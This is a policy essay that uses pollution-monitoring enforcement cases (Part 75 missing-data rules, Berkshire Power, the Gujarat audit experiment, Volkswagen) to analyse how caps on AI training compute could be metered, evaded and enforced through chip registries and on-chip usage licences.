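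Part 75 requires several accuracy checks. In the daily calibration error test, the plant feeds the monitor a gas of known concentration and records how far the reading is off. A linearity check repeats this at several concentrations, because an instrument's error can vary with concentration. Once or twice a year, in a relative accuracy test audit, testers measure the gas in the stack with separate equipment and compare their results with the monitor's. The plant must also record any adjustment that changes how the system measures or reports emissions and explain in writing how it made the adjustment, according to the rule's text as reprinted by J. J. Keller.

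Monitors still break down, and the regulator then needs a figure for the missing hours. eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets substitute values that rise with the length of the outage and with the monitor's record of past failures. The rule measures that record by "monitor data availability", the percentage of operating hours for which the monitor produced valid data. Counting the missing hours as zero would reward a plant for breaking its monitor.

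A hypothetical plant with a constant gas flow emits one ton of SO2 an hour when the concentration is 200 parts per million (ppm). Its monitor fails for 30 hours. The monitor read 200 ppm in the hour before and 220 ppm in the hour after, an average of 210. Over the previous 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 320 ppm (nine-tenths of the readings were no higher), the 95th percentile was 360, and the maximum was 450. The highest concentration the plant could produce (its "maximum potential concentration" under part 75) is 1,500 ppm.

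| Monitor data availability | Substitute for each of the 30 hours | Concentration | SO2 on the plant's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile, or the before-and-after average if higher | 320 ppm | 48 tons |
| 90% to under 95% | 95th percentile, or the before-and-after average if higher | 360 ppm | 54 tons |
| 80% to under 90% | Maximum of the previous 720 valid hours | 450 ppm | 67.5 tons |
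| Under 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 1,500 ppm | 225 tons |

If the plant emitted at 210 ppm throughout, its true total was 31.5 tons. Even with a good record, the owner needs allowances for 16.5 tons more than that, and with a very poor record, for seven times the true total. This gives the owner a strong reason to repair the monitor quickly or keep a certified backup. A plant with a scrubber, which removes SO2 from the gas, may use lower values in the bottom two tiers if it can show that the scrubber was working.

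The rule accounts for which direction favours the owner. For oxygen, and in some cases moisture, a low reading raises the calculated result, so the substitute comes from the bottom of the range.

Short gaps are a weak point. If availability is at least 95% and the outage lasts no more than 24 hours, the substitute for SO2 is the average of the hours before and after. An owner who expected 20 hours at 400 ppm, with hours at 200 ppm on either side, could disable the monitor for those 20 hours and account for 20 tons instead of 40. This would be illegal, and each missing hour lowers the availability figure that eCFR's *§ 75.32 Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* requires owners to calculate. But 5% of a full year's operation is 438 hours, enough for 21 such gaps before the stricter tier applies. The rule for nitrogen oxides is better here because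 it fills a short gap with the average of earlier hours at a similar load, which the owner can't control by choosing when the gap begins and ends.

### A monitor that read low

An owner who can't profit from a monitor that stops reporting may prefer one that reads low. At Berkshire Power Plant in Agawam, Massachusetts, managers had employees tamper with the emission monitors from about 2008 until March 2011. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Berkshire Power Manager Sentenced For Conspiring to Tamper*, the employees first lowered the readings by a constant amount, about 0.5 ppm, which triggered no alarm. Before the independent annual audits in 2009 and 2010, the maintenance manager had an employee remove the adjustment and put it back afterwards. So the auditors tested an accurate monitor, and the plant sent their results to the regulators.

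By 2010 the false readings no longer hid enough pollution for the plant to run at full power within its permit, so the managers ordered larger adjustments. Honest readings would have meant losing revenue by cutting output or closing the plant for repairs, according to *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Agree to Plead* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2016).

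Employees of the contractor that operated the plant had done the tampering, and the contractor took the lead in disclosing it to the authorities. A court ordered the plant's owner and its management company to pay $7.25 million. The maintenance manager received probation and a $5,000 fine.

Part 75's substitute values would not have helped, because the data were never missing. The audit failed because the plant knew when to expect it. An unannounced visit might have found the adjustment in place, and a log of adjustments that the plant's staff could not edit might also have revealed it.

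### The Gujarat audit experiment

Another problem is an auditor who would rather not find violations. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory chooses and pays. The auditor visits in three seasons, samples the air and water, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. They limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the board strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate.

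By 2009 the factories, the auditors and the board all considered the audit reports unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

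The researchers worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. In the reformed group, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges also repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and typically ten days later, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" would happen but not where.

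In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of that year the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning to their auditors, so the researchers could compare audit reports with back-check readings in both groups.

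Under the old system, the auditors' reports were badly wrong. For airborne particles, they put 93% of plants within the legal limit, including 73% between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. An invented figure just under the limit makes a factory look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. This figure is not a precise estimate for the whole region, because when choosing plants to back-check, the researchers favoured those whose auditors also worked in the reformed group.

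The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. For airborne particles, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed group. So the improvement can't be due simply to more honest firms joining the new scheme.

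The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every reformed plant got all of them. There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped, since reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) when it began, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. If auditors were only paid more, they could take the money and keep inventing readings, and back-checks alone would leave them a reason to be lenient if factories could still choose whom to hire.

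About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping their most extreme readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

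The board's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore risked little by reporting honestly, unlike the worst polluters. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant, including the factories' spending to reduce pollution, and produced benefits of $7,300.

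### A machine that recognised its test

The factories in Gujarat arranged audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls harder on those days. Volkswagen automated a similar trick. US regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds. They needed a repeatable test to compare one car with another, but repeatability also made the test recognisable. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on, and reduced their effect in normal driving.

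According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's instruments were accurate and nobody had tampered with them, so better calibration or stronger seals would not have exposed the cheating.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, tested Volkswagen diesels on the road and found more pollution than the official results implied. Their measurements did not prove that the cars contained cheating software, since a faulty part might also have raised emissions, but regulators demanded an explanation for the discrepancy. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification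 tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

EPA changed its testing within a week of accusing Volkswagen. On 25 September it began testing all 2015 and 2016 light diesel models on sale in the United States with procedures designed to detect such software. These tests led directly to a second case in November, over Volkswagen's larger diesel engines, according to an official release reprinted by ScienceBlog. Volkswagen then told EPA that all its larger diesel models sold there since 2009 had contained the device. In January 2017 it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

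### Carrying the lessons to AI hardware

A compute cap could use the missing-data rule with little change. If the meters on 10,000 accelerators stopped reporting for 30 hours, the verifier could count all 300,000 chip-hours at the chips' full rated speed. An operator whose chips achieved only 40% of that speed would lose 2.5 times as much of its allowance as the work required. The maximum is also easier to establish for a chip than for a power station, because chip makers publish it. But if the cap counts only hours and the chips run day and night anyway, the operator would lose no extra allowance when a meter stopped reporting, and the verifier would lose its record of when the chips were busy.

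Gujarat's auditors and the worst ELD vendors both served customers who had reason to prefer lenient records. AI companies that hired their own auditors would create the same conflict of interest. Random assignment helped in Gujarat, but the first year of the experiment used 42 audit firms, most of which could do roughly the same job. Few firms may be able to audit a large AI cluster, and those few might want other work from the companies they audit. Paying auditors from a central fund would be easier to copy than assigning them at random.

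Back-checks are harder to apply to AI training. A factory's emissions will probably be much the same ten days later, so a second team can measure almost the same thing. A training run may be over by then, and the second team would have to rely on records from the time. Unannounced visits would still make it riskier to bias a meter between audits, as Berkshire's managers did. An audit would also miss any machines that an operator had left off its list. In Gujarat, 26% to 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and the reforms made no clear difference to that share.

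An 80% cut in false reports is a very good result for pollution, because the harm adds up across hundreds of factories and each honest report can reduce it. But the harm from exceeding a compute cap could come mostly from one large training run, so the cap might still fail if four of five operators became honest and the fifth hid such a run.

The size of the operator matters too. Gujarat's factories were small or medium-sized, and losing their electricity was a serious threat. A company that expects a decisive lead from an extra month of training might accept a fine that would ruin a textile plant. A government that runs its own cluster might not fear a fine.

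The lorry, Berkshire and Volkswagen cases also involve only cheating that someone noticed or alleged, so they show how people cheat but not how common cheating is. The Gujarat study provides a rate of cheating because the researchers checked plants without waiting for a reason to suspect them. To get a similar rate for compute logs, a verifier would have to inspect operators that nobody suspects, and the operators would have to agree to these inspections before the cap took effect.

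## Setting a compute cap: what to count and for whom

A cap does little good if the meter counts the wrong thing, even when nobody tampers with the meter or misleads an auditor. Capping hours works fairly well for a backup generator, because the engine can burn only so much fuel in an hour, but the owner of an AI cluster can get far more computation out of an hour by adding chips, replacing them with faster ones or writing software that uses them better.

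### What a meter could count

A cluster contains thousands of machines, so a regulator would more likely count chip-hours than run hours, the unit on a generator's meter. One chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour.

Chips could also count their own work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the quantities a chip might meter and the kind of work each indicates. Floating-point operations indicate high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and integer operations indicate a faster, less precise kind. A cap that counted only floating-point operations would therefore miss any training that a developer managed to do in integers. Traffic between chips suggests that they are working on the same job.

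| Unit | What it tracks | What it misses | How easily a verifier can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run hours | Whether a machine is on | Number of chips, their speed and their load | Very easily, with a clock |
| Chip-hours | How many chips ran, and for how long | Chip speed and load | Easily in a cloud, from billing records; elsewhere from the owner's logs |
| Clock cycles | How long a chip ran, and at what clock speed | How much arithmetic it did in each cycle | Fairly easily, with a counter on the chip |
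| Arithmetic operations | The computation itself | What the computation was for | Chips have counters, but not ones built to resist their owners |
| Energy | The load on a whole site | How efficient the chips are, and what they are doing | Easily for a site, from its electricity meter |
| Data moved between chips | Whether chips are cooperating | Work inside one group of chips, and compressed exchanges | With difficulty, because a cluster has so many links |

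James Petrie, one of O'Gara's co-authors, favours clock cycles, the ticks of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. He argues that they are relatively easy to count, harder to tamper with than other measures, and a good proxy for the operations used in training. The proxy is only good while the chip stays busy, because a chip waiting for data uses up cycles without doing arithmetic. A developer who wrote better software could therefore do more training within the same allowance.

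Energy has a similar weakness. A verifier can estimate FLOP from a site's electricity use, but the conversion changes because each new generation of chips does more computation with the same electricity. Data traffic is even harder to turn into a limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider memory and network measurements useful for analysing a cluster, but too complex and variable to trigger a legal restriction.

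Of these units, FLOP is the closest to what a regulator wants to limit, but also the hardest to meter securely. O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering several units at once, so that inspectors can check each reading against the others. If a chip drew full power for a month but its counter recorded very little arithmetic, an inspector would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

### From hours to FLOP

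Suppose a regulator chose hours anyway, because they are so easy to measure. The computation that a cluster can do in a given time is

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

The peak rate is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that rate a workload actually achieves. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which is no longer unusual. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes modern AI clusters as typically having more accelerators than that. Each H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, which is an assumption, the cluster performs

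100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws, would then take about 702 hours, or 29 days. A cap of 100 hours a year, like the one for generators, would allow about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still more than the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

These figures depend heavily on the hardware. The next table keeps 100,000 chips and 40% utilisation but changes the chip and the number format. The peak rates come from hardware data that Rahman (2026) compiled for a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. The A100 is one generation older than the H100, and the GB200 is a newer system.

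| Chip and number format | Peak rate per chip, trillion operations a second | Hours to reach 10^26 FLOP | FLOP in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 2,226 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 702 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,980 | 351 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 309 | 3.2 × 10^25 |

An H100 can process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit numbers, though 8-bit numbers are less precise. A developer who can train in 8-bit arithmetic without losing quality could therefore do up to twice as much training in the same number of hours.

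Utilisation also varies. In 100 hours of 16-bit work, the H100s would perform 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 2.1 × 10^25 at 60%. Under a 100-hour cap, 100,000 A100s at 20% utilisation would perform 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, while 100,000 GB200s at 60% would perform 4.9 × 10^25, about 22 times as much.

The cap also doesn't limit the number of chips. A company with 702,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in its 100 hours and switch the chips off for the rest of the year. This would be extremely wasteful, but the richest companies might be able to afford it.

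A regulator could keep hours as a convenient measure by counting every hour as if the chips ran at full speed, not only the hours when a meter fails. At the chips' full 8-bit speed, 100 hours on the 100,000-chip cluster would use up 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP of the operator's allowance. That is five times what the cluster would actually do in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. An operator who thought this unfair could ask for a lower count and supply evidence of its actual utilisation.

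### Copying the generator rule

People looking for a precedent for compute limits usually turn to nuclear safeguards, as Ansari does. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the generator rule to AI clusters, but most parts of the rule have a fairly clear counterpart in them.

| Part of the rule | Backup generator | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Meter | Non-resettable hour meter on the engine | Counter of chip-hours or FLOP on every chip |
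| Period | Calendar year | Rolling year, perhaps with a lifetime limit for each model |
| Exempt use | Emergencies | Inference, or work that the verifier has checked |
| Record | Hours run and the reason | Jobs run, on which chips, for how long and why |
| Consequence | Loss of emergency status | Chips stop, or the operator pays a fine or loses future allowance |

The period a cap covers matters more for AI chips than for generators, because a developer can save a copy of the model's parameters, switch off the chips and resume training from the same point months later. Under a cap of 100 hours a year, the H100 cluster could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in just over seven years.

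At the moment nobody would wait that long. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, for the longest training run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (growth of hardware efficiency + growth of software efficiency + growth of spending)

Past a certain length, T, a training run produces a worse model than a run that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. In Rahman's calculation, a treaty that sharply slowed all three kinds of growth would raise T to about two years. So if a cap slowed the field, developers would have more reason to spread one run over several annual allowances. A lifetime compute limit for each model would prevent this, and counting compute over a rolling year would stop an operator from using two allowances back to back around New Year.

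The penalty for exceeding the cap is easier to copy, although the generator rule's version is too abrupt to be a good example. Deducting any excess from the next year's allowance would at least make the penalty proportional to the breach. But the deduction would come too late if the excess compute had already produced the AI model that the cap was meant to prevent. This is the main argument for chips that stop automatically at the cap.

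The exemption is the hardest part of the generator rule to copy. The rule doesn't limit emergency use, so that hospitals, for example, don't lose power for the sake of cleaner air. The nearest equivalent in AI is inference, running a finished model to answer users' requests. Stopping inference would interrupt services people rely on, and a regulator concerned about new and more powerful models has less reason to restrict it.

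But an operator could then log a training run as inference. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s 702 hours, so if the chips run all year, the operator could hide it by mislabelling 8% of their annual use. An inspector can check a generator's log by asking the utility whether the power failed. Customers' invoices could similarly confirm some inference, but no customer can confirm the inference that an AI company runs for its own staff.

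Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training that follows the main run, the model produces many attempts at a task and the developer's software adjusts it to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is computationally inference, but its purpose is training. Measurements of a chip's activity may help distinguish kinds of work, but regulators would still have to decide whether to count this work as training or inference. Ansari expects the distinction to become less reliable as training and inference grow more alike.

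Virginia avoids the equivalent problem for generators by capping their total hours. That approach would not suit a chatbot that people use day and night, because a limit of 500 hours would be far too low and a generous limit would hardly restrict training. For example, if the H100 cluster could run for 8,000 hours a year, it would be idle for only about a month, and its owner could still complete eleven training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

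*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more promising method, compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible. The centre must then show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Work is thus exempt only once the verifier has checked it, whereas a generator's emergency hours are exempt unless an inspector disproves the claim.

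A lower limit on training runs requires more thorough checking. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, the verifier of the H100 cluster can leave almost 8% of a year's use unexplained. Scher and others at MIRI proposed a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The cluster could reach that in seven hours, so the verifier would have to account for more than 99.9% of the year's use. An operator with ten such clusters would need to account for ten times as much compute, and the total left unexplained could be no larger than for one cluster.

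### Chip, site, company or training run

The generator rule applies to each engine separately. The equivalent for AI would be a compute allowance for each chip, which suits a meter built into the chip. But an operator's total allowance would grow with every chip it bought, so the rule would also need to limit the number of chips.

A large training run no longer needs to stay in one building, which weakens the case for capping each data centre, even though inspectors can visit a building and count what is in it. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters in a single data centre with 3,072 GPUs, and then across two centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The divided cluster achieved over 96% of the single centre's speed. Nvidia reported this figure for its own software, and the cluster was small by 2026 standards, but other companies are moving in the same direction. Tom's Hardware reports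 that Google has introduced a network for AI work that needs more space or power than one data centre has, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for the same purpose. Distance still causes delays and congestion that engineers have to work around.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, so it considers such a run feasible but not imminent. Even so, a run like this could get around a cap on each site. If twelve sites each stayed just under 10^25 FLOP, they could together put nearly 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP into one model.

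A company-wide cap would add up the compute at all the sites a developer owns. It fits the idea of pacing best, since companies are the competitors who would have to slow down together. Rented chips complicate such a cap, because a developer can divide a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees anything unusual. Ansari compares this to "structuring", in which a money launderer splits a large deposit into amounts that banks don't have to report. In one calculation that Ansari cites, the training of BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP and could in theory have looked like 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

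A developer might get around a cap by setting up a subsidiary or funding a friendly start-up with its own allowance, so the law would need a test of who controls the work. Regulators would also have to decide how much compute each company gets. An equal allowance would suit newcomers, while one based on past use would favour the companies that are already ahead.

Limiting each training run targets the presumed danger most directly, since regulators worry about what a single model can do. But it is hard to decide which work counts as part of a run. Ansari lists four loopholes, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: a developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger one, enlarge a model after its declared training has finished, or use more compute when the model answers questions. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run, so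 a regulator could hardly track every case.

A company-wide total seems best as the main limit, because a company gains nothing by reporting one run as two or moving half of it to another site. A limit on each model could support it. Both limits depend on the verifier knowing which chips each company uses, and on having a company to hold responsible.

### How far training has spread beyond large clusters

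*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that train across several of their own data centres from communities that train models over the internet. A community may have no owner or headquarters, which would leave no obvious party to hold to a cap.

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Low-communication methods make these exchanges less frequent by having each group of chips train its own copy of the model for a while before the groups average their changes. Compression makes each exchange smaller. Training this way is somewhat less efficient than training in one place.

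The largest published example, according to Rahman, dates from March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links, with volunteers free to join and leave. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which trained for 30 steps between exchanges. The participant then sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, heavily rounded. The published settings imply about 2 gigabytes per exchange instead of roughly 290.

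The finished model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, but did worse on several other tests. The comparison is not controlled, because Meta used nearly twice as much data. Still, the result indicates that training over the internet can produce a competent model, though one years behind the best of 2026.

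The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of 10^26. It used roughly eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on a trillion tokens. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier calculation could do the same computation in under three and a half hours.

Covenant's claim to be the largest is disputed. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. The company has a product to promote, and a larger model does not necessarily take more compute, because the total also depends on the amount of training data. Most of the evidence is on a smaller scale. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the results so far as promising but preliminary, particularly for models with a few billion parameters.

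However, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that compute for decentralised training has grown around 20-fold a year. If that pace continued from Covenant-72B, a run would pass 10^25 FLOP after about a year and 10^26 in less than two. Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough hardware for it this decade.

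A rich company trying to evade a cap might find the hardware more easily than a group of volunteers would. Rahman's simulations suggest that such a developer could exceed existing and proposed training thresholds with clusters too small to require registration, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. The central estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models with at most 16 billion parameters, so they become quite uncertain for the largest runs.

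At the speeds Rahman gives, eight B200s exceed the computing power of sixteen H100s, the level at which the MIRI treaty would require registration, so each volunteer behind Covenant-72B would have had to register. Gaming cards would be harder to cover. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an enthusiast for decentralised training, reports that a project called Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June on thousands of mixed GPUs, some of them in gaming machines. The model was small, but a register of data-centre accelerators would presumably leave out chips like these.

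### Counting across providers and finding the chips

A customer could evade a compute cap by splitting a training run among cloud providers, unless someone adds up the usage. Ansari describes a scheme by Egan and Heim in which each provider would track a customer's accumulated chip-hours and give a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A central body could then combine the figures from all providers. It would need to know the type of chip as well as the hours, since 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on H100s but 31 million on GB200s, both in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. A customer who rented 10 million H100 hours from each of seven providers would reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even though each provider might see nothing unusual.

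This depends on providers knowing who their customers are, including who owns a company that rents under an unfamiliar name. It also requires providers in different countries to share what they know. It does not cover chips that developers keep on their own premises.

A chip registry would cover those. It would give each advanced chip a unique identity and a record kept from the factory until its owner scraps it. Ansari rates registries as achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make the relevant chips in 2023. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because a covert operator could spread its hardware over many ordinary-looking sites.

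The registry gives the verifier the total that an individual meter can't provide. If a company has registered 100,000 chips and its usage log accounts for 90,000, an inspector can ask to see the other 10,000. Rahman points out that splitting up a run makes this check somewhat stronger, because scattered chips work less efficiently and the operator needs more of them. Rahman also recommends that the test for registering a cluster cover memory as well as speed. Otherwise an operator can stay under the limit by using slower chips with unusually large memories.

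The chips already in use are the main gap, because nobody has kept a complete record of them. An operator planning to exceed a future cap would have good reason not to declare all of its chips. Inspectors could count the chips at known sites but would have to find the rest through sales records, informants or ordinary intelligence work.

A regulator with a complete list of chips must still decide which of their operations count. Ansari cites a proposal by Casper and colleagues for seven principles of compute accounting, intended to close loopholes created by technical ambiguity. For instance, many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only some of the parameters process each token. If such a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token is twenty times higher when the developer counts all the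 parameters instead of only the active ones. A meter that counted operations would avoid this problem, but a regulator who relied on developers' estimates would need a standard for which parameters to count.

Scher and Thiergart suggest another approach, which is to divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside it. The slow links could carry questions and answers in text but not the much larger amounts of data that chips need to exchange for training. Operators could then reserve these groups for inference, and the exemption would depend partly on the wiring instead of the log. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

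The size of the group matters because a group can still train a model on its own. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 229 days without contacting any chip outside the group. To enforce the limit in the MIRI treaty, the groups would have to be smaller or also carry meters. Against a limit of 10^26 FLOP, groups of 128 would be quite safe without meters, since one group would need more than 60 years to reach it.

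Low-communication training makes limits on bandwidth between groups of chips less effective. Ansari mentions a proposed limit of one gigabyte per second outside an authorised group. At that speed, a participant in Covenant-72B could have sent its 2 gigabytes in about two seconds. A limit designed for text alone could be far tighter, since 2 gigabytes is about 500 million tokens at four bytes each, but it would also prevent the chips from serving images or video. Ansari quotes Al Ramiah and colleagues, who call the long-term value of networking limits "increasingly questionable". They are right about the looser limits, but a text-only limit would still make cooperation between groups very slow.

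### When the same FLOP buys more

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. Rahman uses an estimate that pre-training efficiency triples annually. At that rate, a developer using 10^26 FLOP after two years could train a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. To keep a 10^26 FLOP cap equally strict, a regulator would have to lower it to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two.

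A cap in hours would loosen even faster. According to the figures Rahman uses, the computing speed a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, and spending on the largest training runs grows by a factor of 3.5. If these trends and the improvement in methods continued, the same number of hours would provide about fourteen times as much effective compute after a year. An effective cap would probably slow these trends, which were measured without one, but a regulator who chose hours would still have to revise the limit for hardware and spending as well as for better methods.

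Developers can also get more from a capped run by doing some of the work outside it. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one, and a per-model cap could leave out the computation used to train the larger model, as the EU's count does. A company-wide cap would include both, unless the larger model belonged to someone else. A company could then benefit from a rival's computation and use its own allowance only to train the smaller model.

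Inference creates a similar loophole. A model often does better on a hard problem if it works through more steps, or produces many answers and selects the best. If inference is exempt, a developer who has used up the training allowance can still improve results this way. Including inference in the cap would prevent that, but it would also limit the service for every user.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the limit regularly. The panel would track models' results on a broad set of tests and lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. They want a wide safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

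Ansari cites a warning that lowering the limit enough to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt a great deal of harmless work at universities and ordinary companies. Revisions also tend to come late, because a regulator has to notice technical progress and then go through its procedures. Lowering the limit automatically each year would avoid the delay, but the regulator would have to guess the rate of progress in advance.

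## Meters and usage licences built into the chip

A regulator that has to lower a compute limit every year could do so more easily if the chips enforced the limit. Each chip would carry a meter and a usage licence, which is a signed digital permission to do a stated amount of work. The chip would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. To tighten the cap, the regulator would sign licences for less work. Chip makers already build most of the parts for this, but they designed them for other purposes and to resist a different attacker.

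### Why existing counters fall short

Accelerators already count much of what they do. According to a RAND study that Ansari cites, Nvidia's H100 has performance counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and the data it exchanges with other chips. Programmers use these counters to find out why their code runs slowly. They set a counter to zero, run one part of the program and read the result, so the counter has to be easy to reset. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the user controls such counters directly, which a regulator could not allow. A usage cap needs a running total that the user cannot easily reset.

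A secure meter could count the same quantities, but the operator could not alter it, and it would reset only when permitted, such as when a licence is renewed. O'Gara and colleagues propose that it count arithmetic operations, instructions, memory traffic, data leaving the chip and the use of tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in AI.

Some totals also have to survive a loss of power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest storing them in a monotonic counter, which can only go up and which keeps its value when the chip is off. This is hard to build because flash memory, the usual way to keep data without power, is slow to write and wears out. The chip could save its total once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest figure if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an operator who cut the power 59 minutes after every save could run the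 chip almost continuously without the saved total ever rising. Rounding the total up at each restart would be cheaper than adding a capacitor. If every restart added a full hour, an operator who cut the power early would only waste some of their allowance.

A chip can record small counts more securely by burning one of a row of microscopic fuses each time an event occurs, because a burned fuse is hard to restore. A chip has room for only a limited number of fuses, so they suit counting licences much better than counting operations.

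The chip also needs protected memory for its cryptographic keys, its device number and its record of past licences. Ideally, only one component could write to this memory. O'Gara and colleagues say that the storage chips already use for their configuration is close to what is needed, but that licensing would rewrite it more often and require stricter security. Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders, but under a usage cap the likely attacker is the owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

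### One licence, step by step

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the cycle in detail. It is called offline licensing because the chip needs no live connection to the licence issuer. Petrie proposed it to stop smuggled chips from working, but a regulator could use the same cycle to limit the use of lawful ones.

The licence is a small file that contains a usage allowance, the number of the chip it is for and the licence's own number. The issuer signs the file with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At an assumed two billion cycles a second, a chip would use that up in just under six days.

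When the chip starts, or when its previous allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a licence and makes four checks.

| Check | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| The signature matches the issuer's public key | An owner who writes a licence, or raises the allowance in a genuine one |
| The device number matches the chip | An owner who copies one licence to thousands of chips |
| The licence number is higher than any the chip has used | An owner who loads the same licence again |
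| The allowance is a sensible figure | A malformed licence, such as one with a negative allowance |

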